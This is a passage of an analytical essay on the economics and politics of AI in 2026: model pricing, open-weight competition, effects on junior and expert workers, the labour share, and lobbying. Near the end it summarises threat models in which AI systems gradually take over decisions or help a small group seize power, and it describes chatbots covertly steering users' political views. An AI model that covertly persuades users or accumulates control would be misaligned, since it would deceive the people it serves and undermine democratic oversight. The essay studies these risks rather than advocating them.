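Prices for the best models don't always fall. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the price of a given level of ability can drop quickly. In November the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, and Astra's successor was 20 per cent cheaper per token.

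Competition is at least as strong among cheaper models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives these figures for 9 November:

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | $0.60 |
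| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 28 | $0.58 |

A tax firm whose work needs only a model that scores 36 can therefore pay about a fiftieth of what Muse Wonder costs. If it needs the best model available, it has much less choice.

Many customers do pay for the best model. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on a set of strategy and operations tests, more than 100 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.03, and scored 12 points higher. If each mistake costs a business $1,000, the more expensive model only has to prevent one mistake in about 290 tasks to cover its extra cost. Developers can therefore earn a rent on a fairly small lead where errors are expensive.

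Lower prices don't have to mean lower revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that mid-tier models offered 90 per cent of the best models' capability at a sixth of the cost, and that token use had grown more than 25-fold in a year. A seller that cut its price to a sixth and sold 25 times as much would earn about four times as much revenue.

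### Free models and copied answers

An open-weight model limits what developers can charge for any job it can do. If a tax firm can download a model that prepares returns well enough, no developer can charge the firm much more than it would cost to run that model. How much this protects customers depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average in the first months of 2026, up from its estimate of about three months in October 2025. The gap is larger for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's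 *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 sets of tests, estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. A tax firm's own files are more like a private test, so the longer estimate may be the better guide for customers.

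A few months' delay before a free equivalent appears can determine whether a developer makes or loses money on a model. Suppose the developer spends $6 billion on training and earns $1 billion a month above running costs until the equivalent appears. It loses $2 billion if that takes four months and makes $3 billion if it takes nine.

Customers can already use open-weight models for serious work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it attracted a lot of attention in January 2025.

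However, someone has to pay to train a model before giving it away. Meta did so for years with its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta lost little by releasing them because it earned its money from advertising and had started late. By July 2026 Meta was instead selling access to closed models at low prices, as *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes. The highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch's data from May came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot. In October, Moonshot planned to make its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, free to download within weeks, but it could keep its next model closed.

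Competitors can also learn from a model they can't download. In a method called distillation, a developer sends a rival's model many thousands of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI mentions this as one way Chinese and open-weight developers might keep up with the leaders. Distillation puts the leaders in much the same position as experts facing the Codifier's Curse, since every answer they sell can help someone replace them. It also gives them another reason to keep their best models in-house, where competitors can't collect the answers.

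### Where the money went in 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. At the end of 2023, the company was too small to have its own entry in the market figures that Korinek and Vipra used. So the habits that protected OpenAI did not stop a competitor from building a very large business. But that revenue isn't all profit, because Anthropic has to pay for the computing that serves its customers and for training its next models.

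Much of the industry's spending on computing goes to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) puts the company's revenue for the latest quarter at $115.8 billion, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, and its net income at $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of revenue. That quarterly profit is about as much as Anthropic would take in revenue in a year at its August rate.

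Computing capacity therefore looks like the scarcest of the three assets, at least for now. Anyone who has a model's file can copy it quickly, but building a chip factory takes years. Korinek and Vipra also point out that several stages of chip production have only one or two important suppliers. In early 2024, an investment bank estimated that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the data-centre market for graphics processors, the chips most AI systems run on. Its profits give others a strong reason to compete. Google already designs its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have been developing theirs. If chips became plentiful, the rent could move to developers, to firms that use AI or to customers.

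Some companies could profit whichever part of the AI industry made the most money. Google's parent, Alphabet, designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and builds them into Gmail and its office software. Alphabet and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic. By late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, and Nvidia had invested in OpenAI too. When profit shifts from a developer to its chip supplier, some of the same shareholders may own stakes in both.

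### Hanson's case against all-powerful firms

Predictions that a few giant firms will own everything are much older than AI. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson recalls that people like Marx and Engels expected each industry to become a monopoly, and the monopolies to merge into a few firms that would run the whole economy. Capitalism did produce some very large companies, but nothing close to that concentration. Hanson thinks many people who worry about AI ignore this history.

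Hanson's explanation is that a company does well to make something itself if the thing has to fit closely with its main decisions, or if it would be hard to write a good contract with an outsider. Otherwise it usually does better to buy from a smaller firm. Because of this, he says, most scholars don't expect firms to become huge even without regulation. He accepts that technology companies have other reasons to be large, such as pooled patents, the fixed cost of complying with rules, and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

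Hanson also argues that innovation is rarely "lumpy", or concentrated in a few big advances. He was mainly disputing the idea that one AI system could suddenly overtake the world, but the argument also applies to profits. If progress consists of many small improvements by many people, a leading company owns only some of them and has to buy or copy the rest.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) records his evidence that progress comes mostly from many small advances. In every field, the most cited academic papers account for a fairly small share of citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total gain. Even a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works well.

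### Is one model for every trade an exception?

Hanson expected AI to follow this pattern, with most of its value in specialised tools, and in 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. General-purpose models have since provided evidence against both views. Many services turned out to need similar abilities, as a critic he quotes had thought possible. Preparing a tax return, reviewing a contract and planning maintenance all require a system to read documents, follow instructions and notice contradictions, so a developer can pay to develop those abilities once and sell them to every trade.

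Even if one model can serve many trades, several companies can still compete to supply each trade. Suppose developers earn $20 billion a year above running costs from each of ten trades. If each trade needed a specialised model that cost $8 billion a year, it could support two suppliers, or 20 across the economy. If a general model costs $40 billion a year and serves all ten trades, the economy can support only five developers, but each trade has five suppliers to choose from instead of two.

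General models could thus lead to both lower prices and fewer companies. Each tax firm would have a better choice of supplier, but the whole economy would depend on the same five developers. If two of them merged or one withdrew its model, that would affect every trade.

Hanson's point about making and buying still applies to firms that use AI. They can easily buy access to a model, because developers publish a price per token and customers can often switch developers. A tax firm, for example, can use a model without merging with its developer. A developer has more reason to own data centres or design chips, because it depends heavily on a few suppliers that could raise their prices or favour its competitors.

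A single advance in AI can improve a model's work in dozens of trades, but several competitors usually match it within months. This could change if models became good enough at AI research for the leader's advantage to keep growing. At the present pace of progress, a four-month lag is a modest handicap. If progress became ten times faster, the same four months would contain more than three years' worth of today's advances, and competitors might never offer a close substitute. A growing lead would be a much better reason to treat AI as an exception than one model's ability to serve many trades.

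### Why competition may not help workers

The tax adviser gets none of the $250, whether or not AI developers compete. If a single developer had the only good tax model, it could take most of her work by charging slightly less than she does. If ten developers had one, they would also undercut one another, and she would have to charge about $50 instead of $300 to keep preparing whole returns herself. Competition might send the money to Nvidia's shareholders instead of Anthropic's, or to the partners who own the tax firm, but it wouldn't restore the adviser's lost income. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, could therefore fall even if governments prevented any developer from gaining a monopoly.

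Workers are also customers, and cheaper services make their wages go further. If the price of a tax return falls from $400 to $150, the adviser saves $250 on her own. But if she loses a job that paid $50,000 a year, she would have to save $250 on each of 200 purchases a year to make up for it. The gain is much clearer for a nurse who keeps her job and pays less for tax advice.

Lower prices can also bring in new clients. Advisers now earn $40 per return instead of $300, so they would need 7.5 times as many returns to earn the same total. Such an increase is very unlikely for tax returns, which most people file once a year. It is more plausible for legal advice or custom software, which many people and small firms go without because of the cost. A monopoly developer that kept the price near $400 would attract hardly any of these new clients, so even experts threatened by AI have some reason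 to want developers to compete.

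## What happens to experts' jobs, pay and training over time?

AI can help workers for years and then harm them, depending on how much expertise it can supply and how far along they are in their careers. Beginners who already have jobs tend to benefit first, because AI supplies experience they lack. Employers may then hire fewer beginners, which would eventually leave a profession with fewer experts. Good evidence shows that AI helps beginners, but the evidence about hiring is mixed. Claims about later effects are still mostly theoretical, because too little time has passed to test them.

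### Beginners catch up

The customer-support agents who caught up with more experienced colleagues all worked for one company, which had hired them for the same job. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested people with much more varied schooling. The researchers gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem like one they might face at work, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant.

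Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated ones (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the more educated group did better than about 71 per cent of the less educated group. The magazine Social Europe notes that AI closed roughly three-quarters of the gap, which would reduce that figure to about 55 per cent.

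The participants then did another exercise without AI, and the more educated again did better. Cruces and colleagues conclude that AI had narrowed the differences in what people could produce, but that differences in their underlying skill remained. The customer-support agents did keep some of their improvement when their tool failed, but they had used it for months. A beginner who performs well only with AI has few skills of her own to offer another employer, and her current employer can replace her with anyone who has the same tool.

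### Losing the easy tasks or the expert ones

AI can also change the pay of people who don't need its help. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on whether automation removes an occupation's easy tasks or its expert ones. Suppose a tax adviser spends half her week typing in figures from receipts and the other half deciding which reliefs her clients can claim. If software reads the receipts, only the difficult half of her job remains. Fewer people can do it, so it pays better, but the firm needs fewer advisers. If the software finds the reliefs instead, she is left with typing and talking to clients. Many more people can do that, so pay falls and firms can afford to hire more advisers.

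In data covering four decades, Autor and Thompson found that pay rose and employment fell in occupations where automation had removed the easier tasks, while pay fell and employment rose where it had removed the expert ones. MIT's Sloan business school gives the example of inventory clerks. After computers took over their most expert tasks, the number of clerks more than doubled and their real wages fell by 13 per cent. An occupation can therefore grow even when it no longer needs experts, so the number of jobs alone is a poor measure of how experts are doing.

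### Adviser or co-worker

Ide and Talamàs's model follows these effects through a whole economy. In the model, a typical firm has workers who solve what they can and an expert who deals with the rest. The number of workers one expert can support is

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

where z is the share of problems a worker can solve alone, and h is the time the expert needs for one question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a whole job. If workers can solve 60 per cent of their problems and a question takes half as long as a job, the expert can support five of them. Suppose each job takes a day and the expert can solve 95 per cent of all problems. Her team then completes 4.75 jobs a day on average, while she would complete 0.95 working alone. If her workers could solve 80 per cent, she could support ten.

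The model represents AI as a large number of identical agents, each with a fixed amount of knowledge. AI co-workers can do whole jobs by themselves and answer questions, while AI advisers can only answer questions.

Suppose a completed job is worth $100, computing is plentiful, and people range evenly from those who can solve no problems alone to those who can solve all of them. If a question still takes half as long as a job, Ide and Talamàs's equations give these daily wages:

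| Share of problems a person can solve alone | No AI | Co-worker that can solve 42.5% | Co-worker that can solve 85% | Adviser that can solve 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36 | $27 | $43 | $85 |
| 42.5% | $58 | $43 | $61 | $85 |
| 85% | $100 | $148 | $85 | $91 |
| All | $158 | $200 | $200 | $124 |

The weaker co-worker harms beginners because it competes with them for routine work. It also draws the best experts away to supervise it, so beginners must ask less knowledgeable people for help. The stronger co-worker still competes with beginners, but it can answer their questions cheaply, and they gain on balance.

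An expert who can solve 85 per cent of problems earns $148 a day while AI is weak, up from $100, because she can supervise a team of cheap AI workers. Once AI can solve as many problems as she can, her pay drops to $85, the price of renting an AI agent that can replace her. Her early raise is therefore a poor guide to AI's later effect on her pay.

An AI that only gives advice helps beginners the most, since it answers their questions without taking their jobs. The best experts are worse off, because it competes with them in giving advice and can't do routine work for them. The economy also produces less than it would with an equally capable AI that could do the work itself.

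Ide and Talamàs assume there is always more work than people and AI can do. They show that without this assumption, everyone who knew less than the AI would become unemployed, and that if AI could solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people would be worse off. Nobody in their model learns anything, so it can't show what happens to a beginner who would have become an expert.

The effects can also differ between countries. Where fewer people are highly educated, people can work as experts with less knowledge, so AI that replaces routine workers in a rich country might replace experts in a poorer one and help beginners there. But according to Social Europe, India and the Philippines have built export industries on educated labour, and AI in a data centre can now do some of that work. Beginners in the Philippines could get excellent advice from AI and still lose their foreign customers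 to it.

Most experiments, including the one by Cruces and colleagues, have tested AI as an adviser. Their encouraging results may not apply to agents that do the work themselves. Ide and Talamàs cite evidence that after ChatGPT's release, American job advertisements for entry-level office work declined while those for executives increased, as the model would predict for a weak AI co-worker. AI has since become much better at working alone, and the best agents now match professionals on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

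### Fewer first jobs

The most closely watched evidence on hiring comes from the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compares employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

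Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, so there is no sign of general job losses.

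The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate. Base pay has hardly diverged. The decline in young workers' employment is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons not to blame AI for the whole gap. One is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 percentage points at ADP's firms, but by only 2.2 points in a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's sample has too many large firms to represent the whole country.

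The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and begun to decline before ChatGPT existed. But by November 2022 they were back to roughly their earlier position relative to other occupations, so a return to normal would not explain why they kept falling for more than three years afterward.

Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the gap between the most and least exposed groups from about 18 points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt graduate jobs, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may hurt them because it is good at the codified knowledge that universities teach, in which case the comparison removes part of AI's effect.

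### Remote work, Denmark and Australia

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to junior workers was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level, according to Fortune (2026). They think remote work may be the main cause. People who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly from colleagues, which makes beginners a worse investment.

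The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones AI can affect. Rankings of occupations by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. High exposure to either one, taken alone, predicts a fall of about 5 points in the junior share of hires. When Lambert and Schindler consider both together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

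Brynjolfsson and colleagues also allowed for remote work, using the payroll data, but got a different result. Their 18-point gap shrank only to about 15 points. They also found a decline in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They attribute the disagreement to Lambert and Schindler's use of online career profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records.

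The timing partly supports both explanations. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started the decline. But remote work doesn't easily explain why the American gap was still widening in 2026. The two causes may also work together, as Forked Lightning argues, because remote work put routine office tasks into a form a machine could read. A junior analyst who gets instructions by message and returns a file is easier to replace with an AI agent than one who sits in on meetings.

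A more direct test is to compare workplaces by their use of AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, and matched their answers to official records of employment and pay. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Using chatbots also had close to zero effect on workers' average earnings and hours, and the data rule out effects larger than 2 per cent.

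The Danish study is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early decline. But its records end in December 2024, when chatbots mostly gave advice, so it can't show what effect agents have had since. It could also miss some indirect effects. For example, a law firm without AI might stop hiring because it lost clients to a firm that uses AI. American evidence also conflicts with the Danish finding. Lambert and Schindler cite work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who identified firms adopting AI by their job advertisements for staff to integrate it, and found that junior employment declined at those firms.

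*AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report by Australia's federal employment department (DEWR), found that young people's jobs had mostly held up. Employment grew slightly faster among people aged 20 to 24 than among older people, and a larger share of young graduates were working in graduate-level jobs. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment across all ages grew by 5.6 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. The department's statistical model links AI exposure to slightly weaker job growth, but the link disappears when the model uses other measures of exposure or leaves out the pandemic years.

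These results seem to conflict with Lambert and Schindler's, whose data show a large fall in the junior share of hires in Australia as well. Both can be right, because the junior share can fall without any loss of junior jobs. This would happen if firms hired more senior people and the same number of beginners.

### Who learns from whom

A profession can lose expertise even if it hires as many beginners as before. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide models an economy in which everyone is first a novice and then an expert. Each novice picks up tacit knowledge by working for one expert, while an expert can have several novices. The economy grows because the best experts each pass on their skill to several people.

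Novices would pay a lot to work for the best experts, but most have no savings. They can't borrow the money either, because a bank can't repossess what a person has learned. Their only option is to do routine work for low wages in exchange for training. Automation makes this work less valuable, so the best experts take on fewer novices, and the rest have to learn from less skilled experts.

Suppose ten outstanding tax advisers train five novices each. The next generation has 50 outstanding advisers, and the one after that has 250. If AI takes over enough routine work that each adviser needs only three novices, those generations have only 30 and 90. The other novices may still find jobs, so the shortfall would not appear in employment figures. Output would rise at first because AI does the routine work better.

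Automation can also lead experts to take on more novices. If it saved each adviser enough time to handle twice as many cases, and each batch of cases that used to need five novices now needed three, she would take on six. The second generation would then have 360 outstanding advisers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* suggests that the early evidence fits displacement better, perhaps because AI has so far saved experts too little time, or because a person can supervise only so much at once. Anecdotal reports also describe graduates taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, but nobody has yet systematically tracked whom young workers learn from.

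New kinds of work could also help. In the Danish survey, about 17 per cent of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted AI had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or fitting AI into the firm's routines. Novices who do this work alongside a good expert can still learn from her.

The weakest assumption in Ide's model, for this purpose, is that novices can learn tacit knowledge only by working with an expert. The customer-support tool passed some of the best agents' habits to people who may never have met them. An AI tutor could teach any number of novices at once, which would remove the shortage of good mentors. But the experiment by Cruces and colleagues shows that people can do better with AI without becoming more skilled, so how much novices learn depends a lot on whether they use it to practise or to finish the task.

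### The Missing Junior Loop

Catalini and colleagues describe a more drastic possibility, the Missing Junior Loop, in which the training jobs themselves disappear. People become experts by doing years of routine work, so firms that automate this work cut off the supply of people who could later check what AI produces. Meanwhile, the Codifier's Curse makes their existing experts less valuable. Firms would end up with people deciding what to do, machines doing it, and a shrinking group of overworked experts taking responsibility for the results.

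The damage would take a long time to appear. In a hypothetical profession of 100,000 specialists, 3,000 retire each year and 3,000 newly qualified people replace them after eight years of training. If employers cut their intake of trainees by a fifth, the number of specialists would stay the same for eight years, because people already in training would continue to qualify. It would then fall by 600 a year, reaching 94,000 after ten more years. If employers then restored the old intake, the number would keep falling for another eight years, to 89,200.

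An individual firm has little reason to prevent this. It pays for a trainee's mistakes and her supervisor's time, and a competitor may hire her as soon as she qualifies. Firms have always faced this problem, but trainees used to do enough useful routine work to cover much of the cost. If an agent does that work for less, the firm has to bear the full cost of training.

Catalini and colleagues think that simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience. A trainee doctor could see hundreds of rare cases in a year, and a trainee lawyer could negotiate against an AI opponent every day. This seems most promising where a simulator can show trainees whether they were right. It is harder to simulate a client who hides something, or the consequences of advice that turns out badly five years later.

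If AI became good enough to check its own work, a shortage of experts would do less harm to the quality of tax advice or medical care. But patients and clients would still depend on the AI's owners, and fewer people would be able to tell them when the AI was wrong.

### Bargaining power and the labour share

More equal wages do not guarantee workers a larger share of what the economy produces. Suppose a small firm earns $200,000 a year and pays a junior accountant $60,000 and a senior one $120,000. That leaves $20,000 for the owner, so the labour share is 90 per cent. With AI, the firm earns $250,000, pays each accountant $85,000, and divides the remaining $80,000 between its owner and its AI supplier. The pay gap is gone and the junior accountant is much better off, but the labour share has fallen to 68 per cent.

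In Ide and Talamàs's model, labour's share of income depends on whether AI can work alone. Before AI arrives, labour receives all income because the model includes no other capital. An AI co-worker, which can work alone, raises total wages, but labour's share falls because the owners of the computers collect $42.50 or $85 a day for each agent in the example above. With an AI adviser, which can't work alone, computing is plentiful and costs nothing to rent, so labour still receives all income. This result depends on competition, since a developer with no close rivals could charge for advice too.

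Social Europe adds that the gains to owners of capital can compound over time, citing a model by the economist Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth. Households that already own a lot receive most of the gain and can reinvest it, while people who live on their wages have little to invest.

The payroll and Danish studies show no general fall in pay so far, but they don't measure the labour share, meaning workers' share of income. That share can fall without any pay cuts if profits grow faster than wages. ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs that are highly exposed to AI. Wages usually adjust slowly, so employers may stop hiring long before they offer lower pay.

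Experts' bargaining power can decline before their pay does. A senior tax adviser can negotiate a rise because her firm would lose clients if she left. If a junior colleague with a good AI model could keep those clients, the firm can refuse her, even if it never replaces her. Strikes also lose force when software can do much of the strikers' work.

A shortage of new experts could protect existing ones for as long as clients, courts or insurers insist that a qualified person check the work, and a few experts could become very well paid. But they would be a smaller and older group, and labour's share of income could still be low despite their high pay. They would also have gained from AI while it was replacing their juniors, as the expert on $148 a day does, so they would have little reason to object until it could replace them too.

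## How could control of know-how become political power?

Economic power becomes political power only through something that governments or voters depend on. If a company's AI model replaces a tax adviser, she can still vote, go to court and join a protest, and the company still cannot pass a law. There are five likely channels from economic to political power: money for lobbying and campaigns, control over the information people receive, governments' reliance on a few suppliers of expertise, rulers' reduced need for people who can refuse an order, and a tax base that depends less on wages.

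### Four accounts of the danger

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Carvalho imagines that human-level AI stays very expensive to build. To keep ahead of China, the US government exempts the leading developers from ordinary rules and helps finance them, until they and the security agencies form what he calls "the AI complex". The complex then uses its profits to buy political influence. Later, democracy weakens. Carvalho argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because workers could riot or stop the factories. Elites with capable AI and robots would have less to fear from workers, even if competition kept AI companies' profits low.

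In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future AI economy to an oil state. Governments and companies invest in people largely because productive people bring in taxes and profits. A government that gets its money from oil gains little from good schools. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have a similar effect.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need people's work to run. Competition could replace people with AI in one role after another, until they had little influence of either kind. This could happen without anyone planning it, and the people at the top could eventually lose control too, as AI systems take over the decisions.

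Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project could deliberately use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

| Account | Who ends up with power | AI it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Carvalho | AI companies, allied officials and a wealthy elite | Human-level AI, plus capable robots for the later stages |
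| Drago and Laine | Governments and companies that live on AI income | AI that can do most people's jobs |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Possibly no human being | Ordinary AI at first, then AI that outperforms people in almost every role |
| Davidson and colleagues | A small group that sets out to take it | AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development |

None of these accounts can happen in full with cheap expertise alone. But companies can lobby with ordinary profits, and AI that is merely good and cheap is enough for a government to become dependent on a supplier or replace many of its office staff. Replacing soldiers, or the workers who earn most of the wages that governments tax, would take much more capable systems.

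### Money for lobbying and campaigns

AI companies and their owners can spend their profits on lobbyists, campaign advertisements and jobs for former officials. The economist Paul Krugman argued in October 2026 that a falling labour share feeds oligarchy, the dominance of a small and very rich class, because capital is so unequally held. A retired nurse with a small pension fund and a billionaire both own capital, but most of any increase in profits goes to people like the billionaire. The share of national income that goes to the richest 1 per cent is

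top share = L × w + (1 − L) × k

where L is the labour share, w is the richest 1 per cent's share of all wages, and k is their share of all income from capital. Suppose w is 7 per cent and k is 40 per cent. With a labour share of 60 per cent, the richest 1 per cent receive 20.2 per cent of national income. If the labour share falls to 50 per cent, they receive 23.5 per cent, even though nobody's slice of wages or of capital has changed. If capital were spread as evenly as wages, k would equal w and the fall would make no difference to them.

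Krugman's argument depends on wealth buying political influence, but not on human-level AI or even mass unemployment, which he thinks unlikely. He expects slower wage growth, because spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and factories, which employ far more people for the same money.

The best-known evidence that wealth brings political influence comes from the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. In 2014 they compared survey answers on 1,779 proposed changes to American policy with what the government then did. After accounting for the views of affluent people and interest groups, they found that the views of middle-income people had almost no separate effect. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell whose views mattered. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien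 found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and that the affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those.

Gilens and Page used the views of people at the 90th percentile of income to represent the affluent. In 2012, that meant about $146,000 a year. Many senior tax advisers earn that much. If AI reduces the pay of such experts, political influence could shift from them to people far richer than anyone the surveys could measure.

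AI companies' spending on lobbying is rising quickly from a low level. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each set a company record in the third quarter of 2026 and reported $5.79 million between them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Google alone regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic spent $2.11 million, or about 13 cents for every $1,000 of revenue at its August rate.

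The company could afford to spend a hundred times as much on lobbying. Perhaps it doesn't because extra lobbying buys little. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth. They found that campaign contributions had little effect on how legislators voted.

The industry spent much more on the 2026 midterm elections, and it funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two rival funding networks. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive,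 Dario Amodei. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of the candidates it backed were going to win anyway. Just before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated that only 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

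The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and he lost his primary, but Public First had spent $15 million to support him, so money alone can't explain the result. After his defeat, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million.

Technology's biggest donors did badly in November's elections. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The money may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it in a year when Democrats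 were winning almost everywhere.

Money probably matters more in decisions that few voters follow, such as how a regulator defines a dangerous model. It is also more effective when the aim is to block a change. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so a company that likes the current rules needs only 41 senators to block a bill that would change them.

### Control over what people read and hear

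A company whose chatbot serves hundreds of millions of people could instruct it to argue for a party. It could also do something less noticeable, such as choosing which facts come first in an answer. According to Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), surveys suggest that 8 to 40 per cent of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the question's wording.

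AI models are very persuasive when people agree to listen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further still. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

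AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

People in such experiments agree to a conversation and are paid to finish it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic kind of manipulation on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force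 its users to sit through an argument.

A one-point shift could still decide a close election if one company pushed all its users in the same direction. But the experiment measured opinions about one policy, and people probably change their votes less readily than their opinions. The company would also have to keep this influence secret from its own staff and outside researchers.

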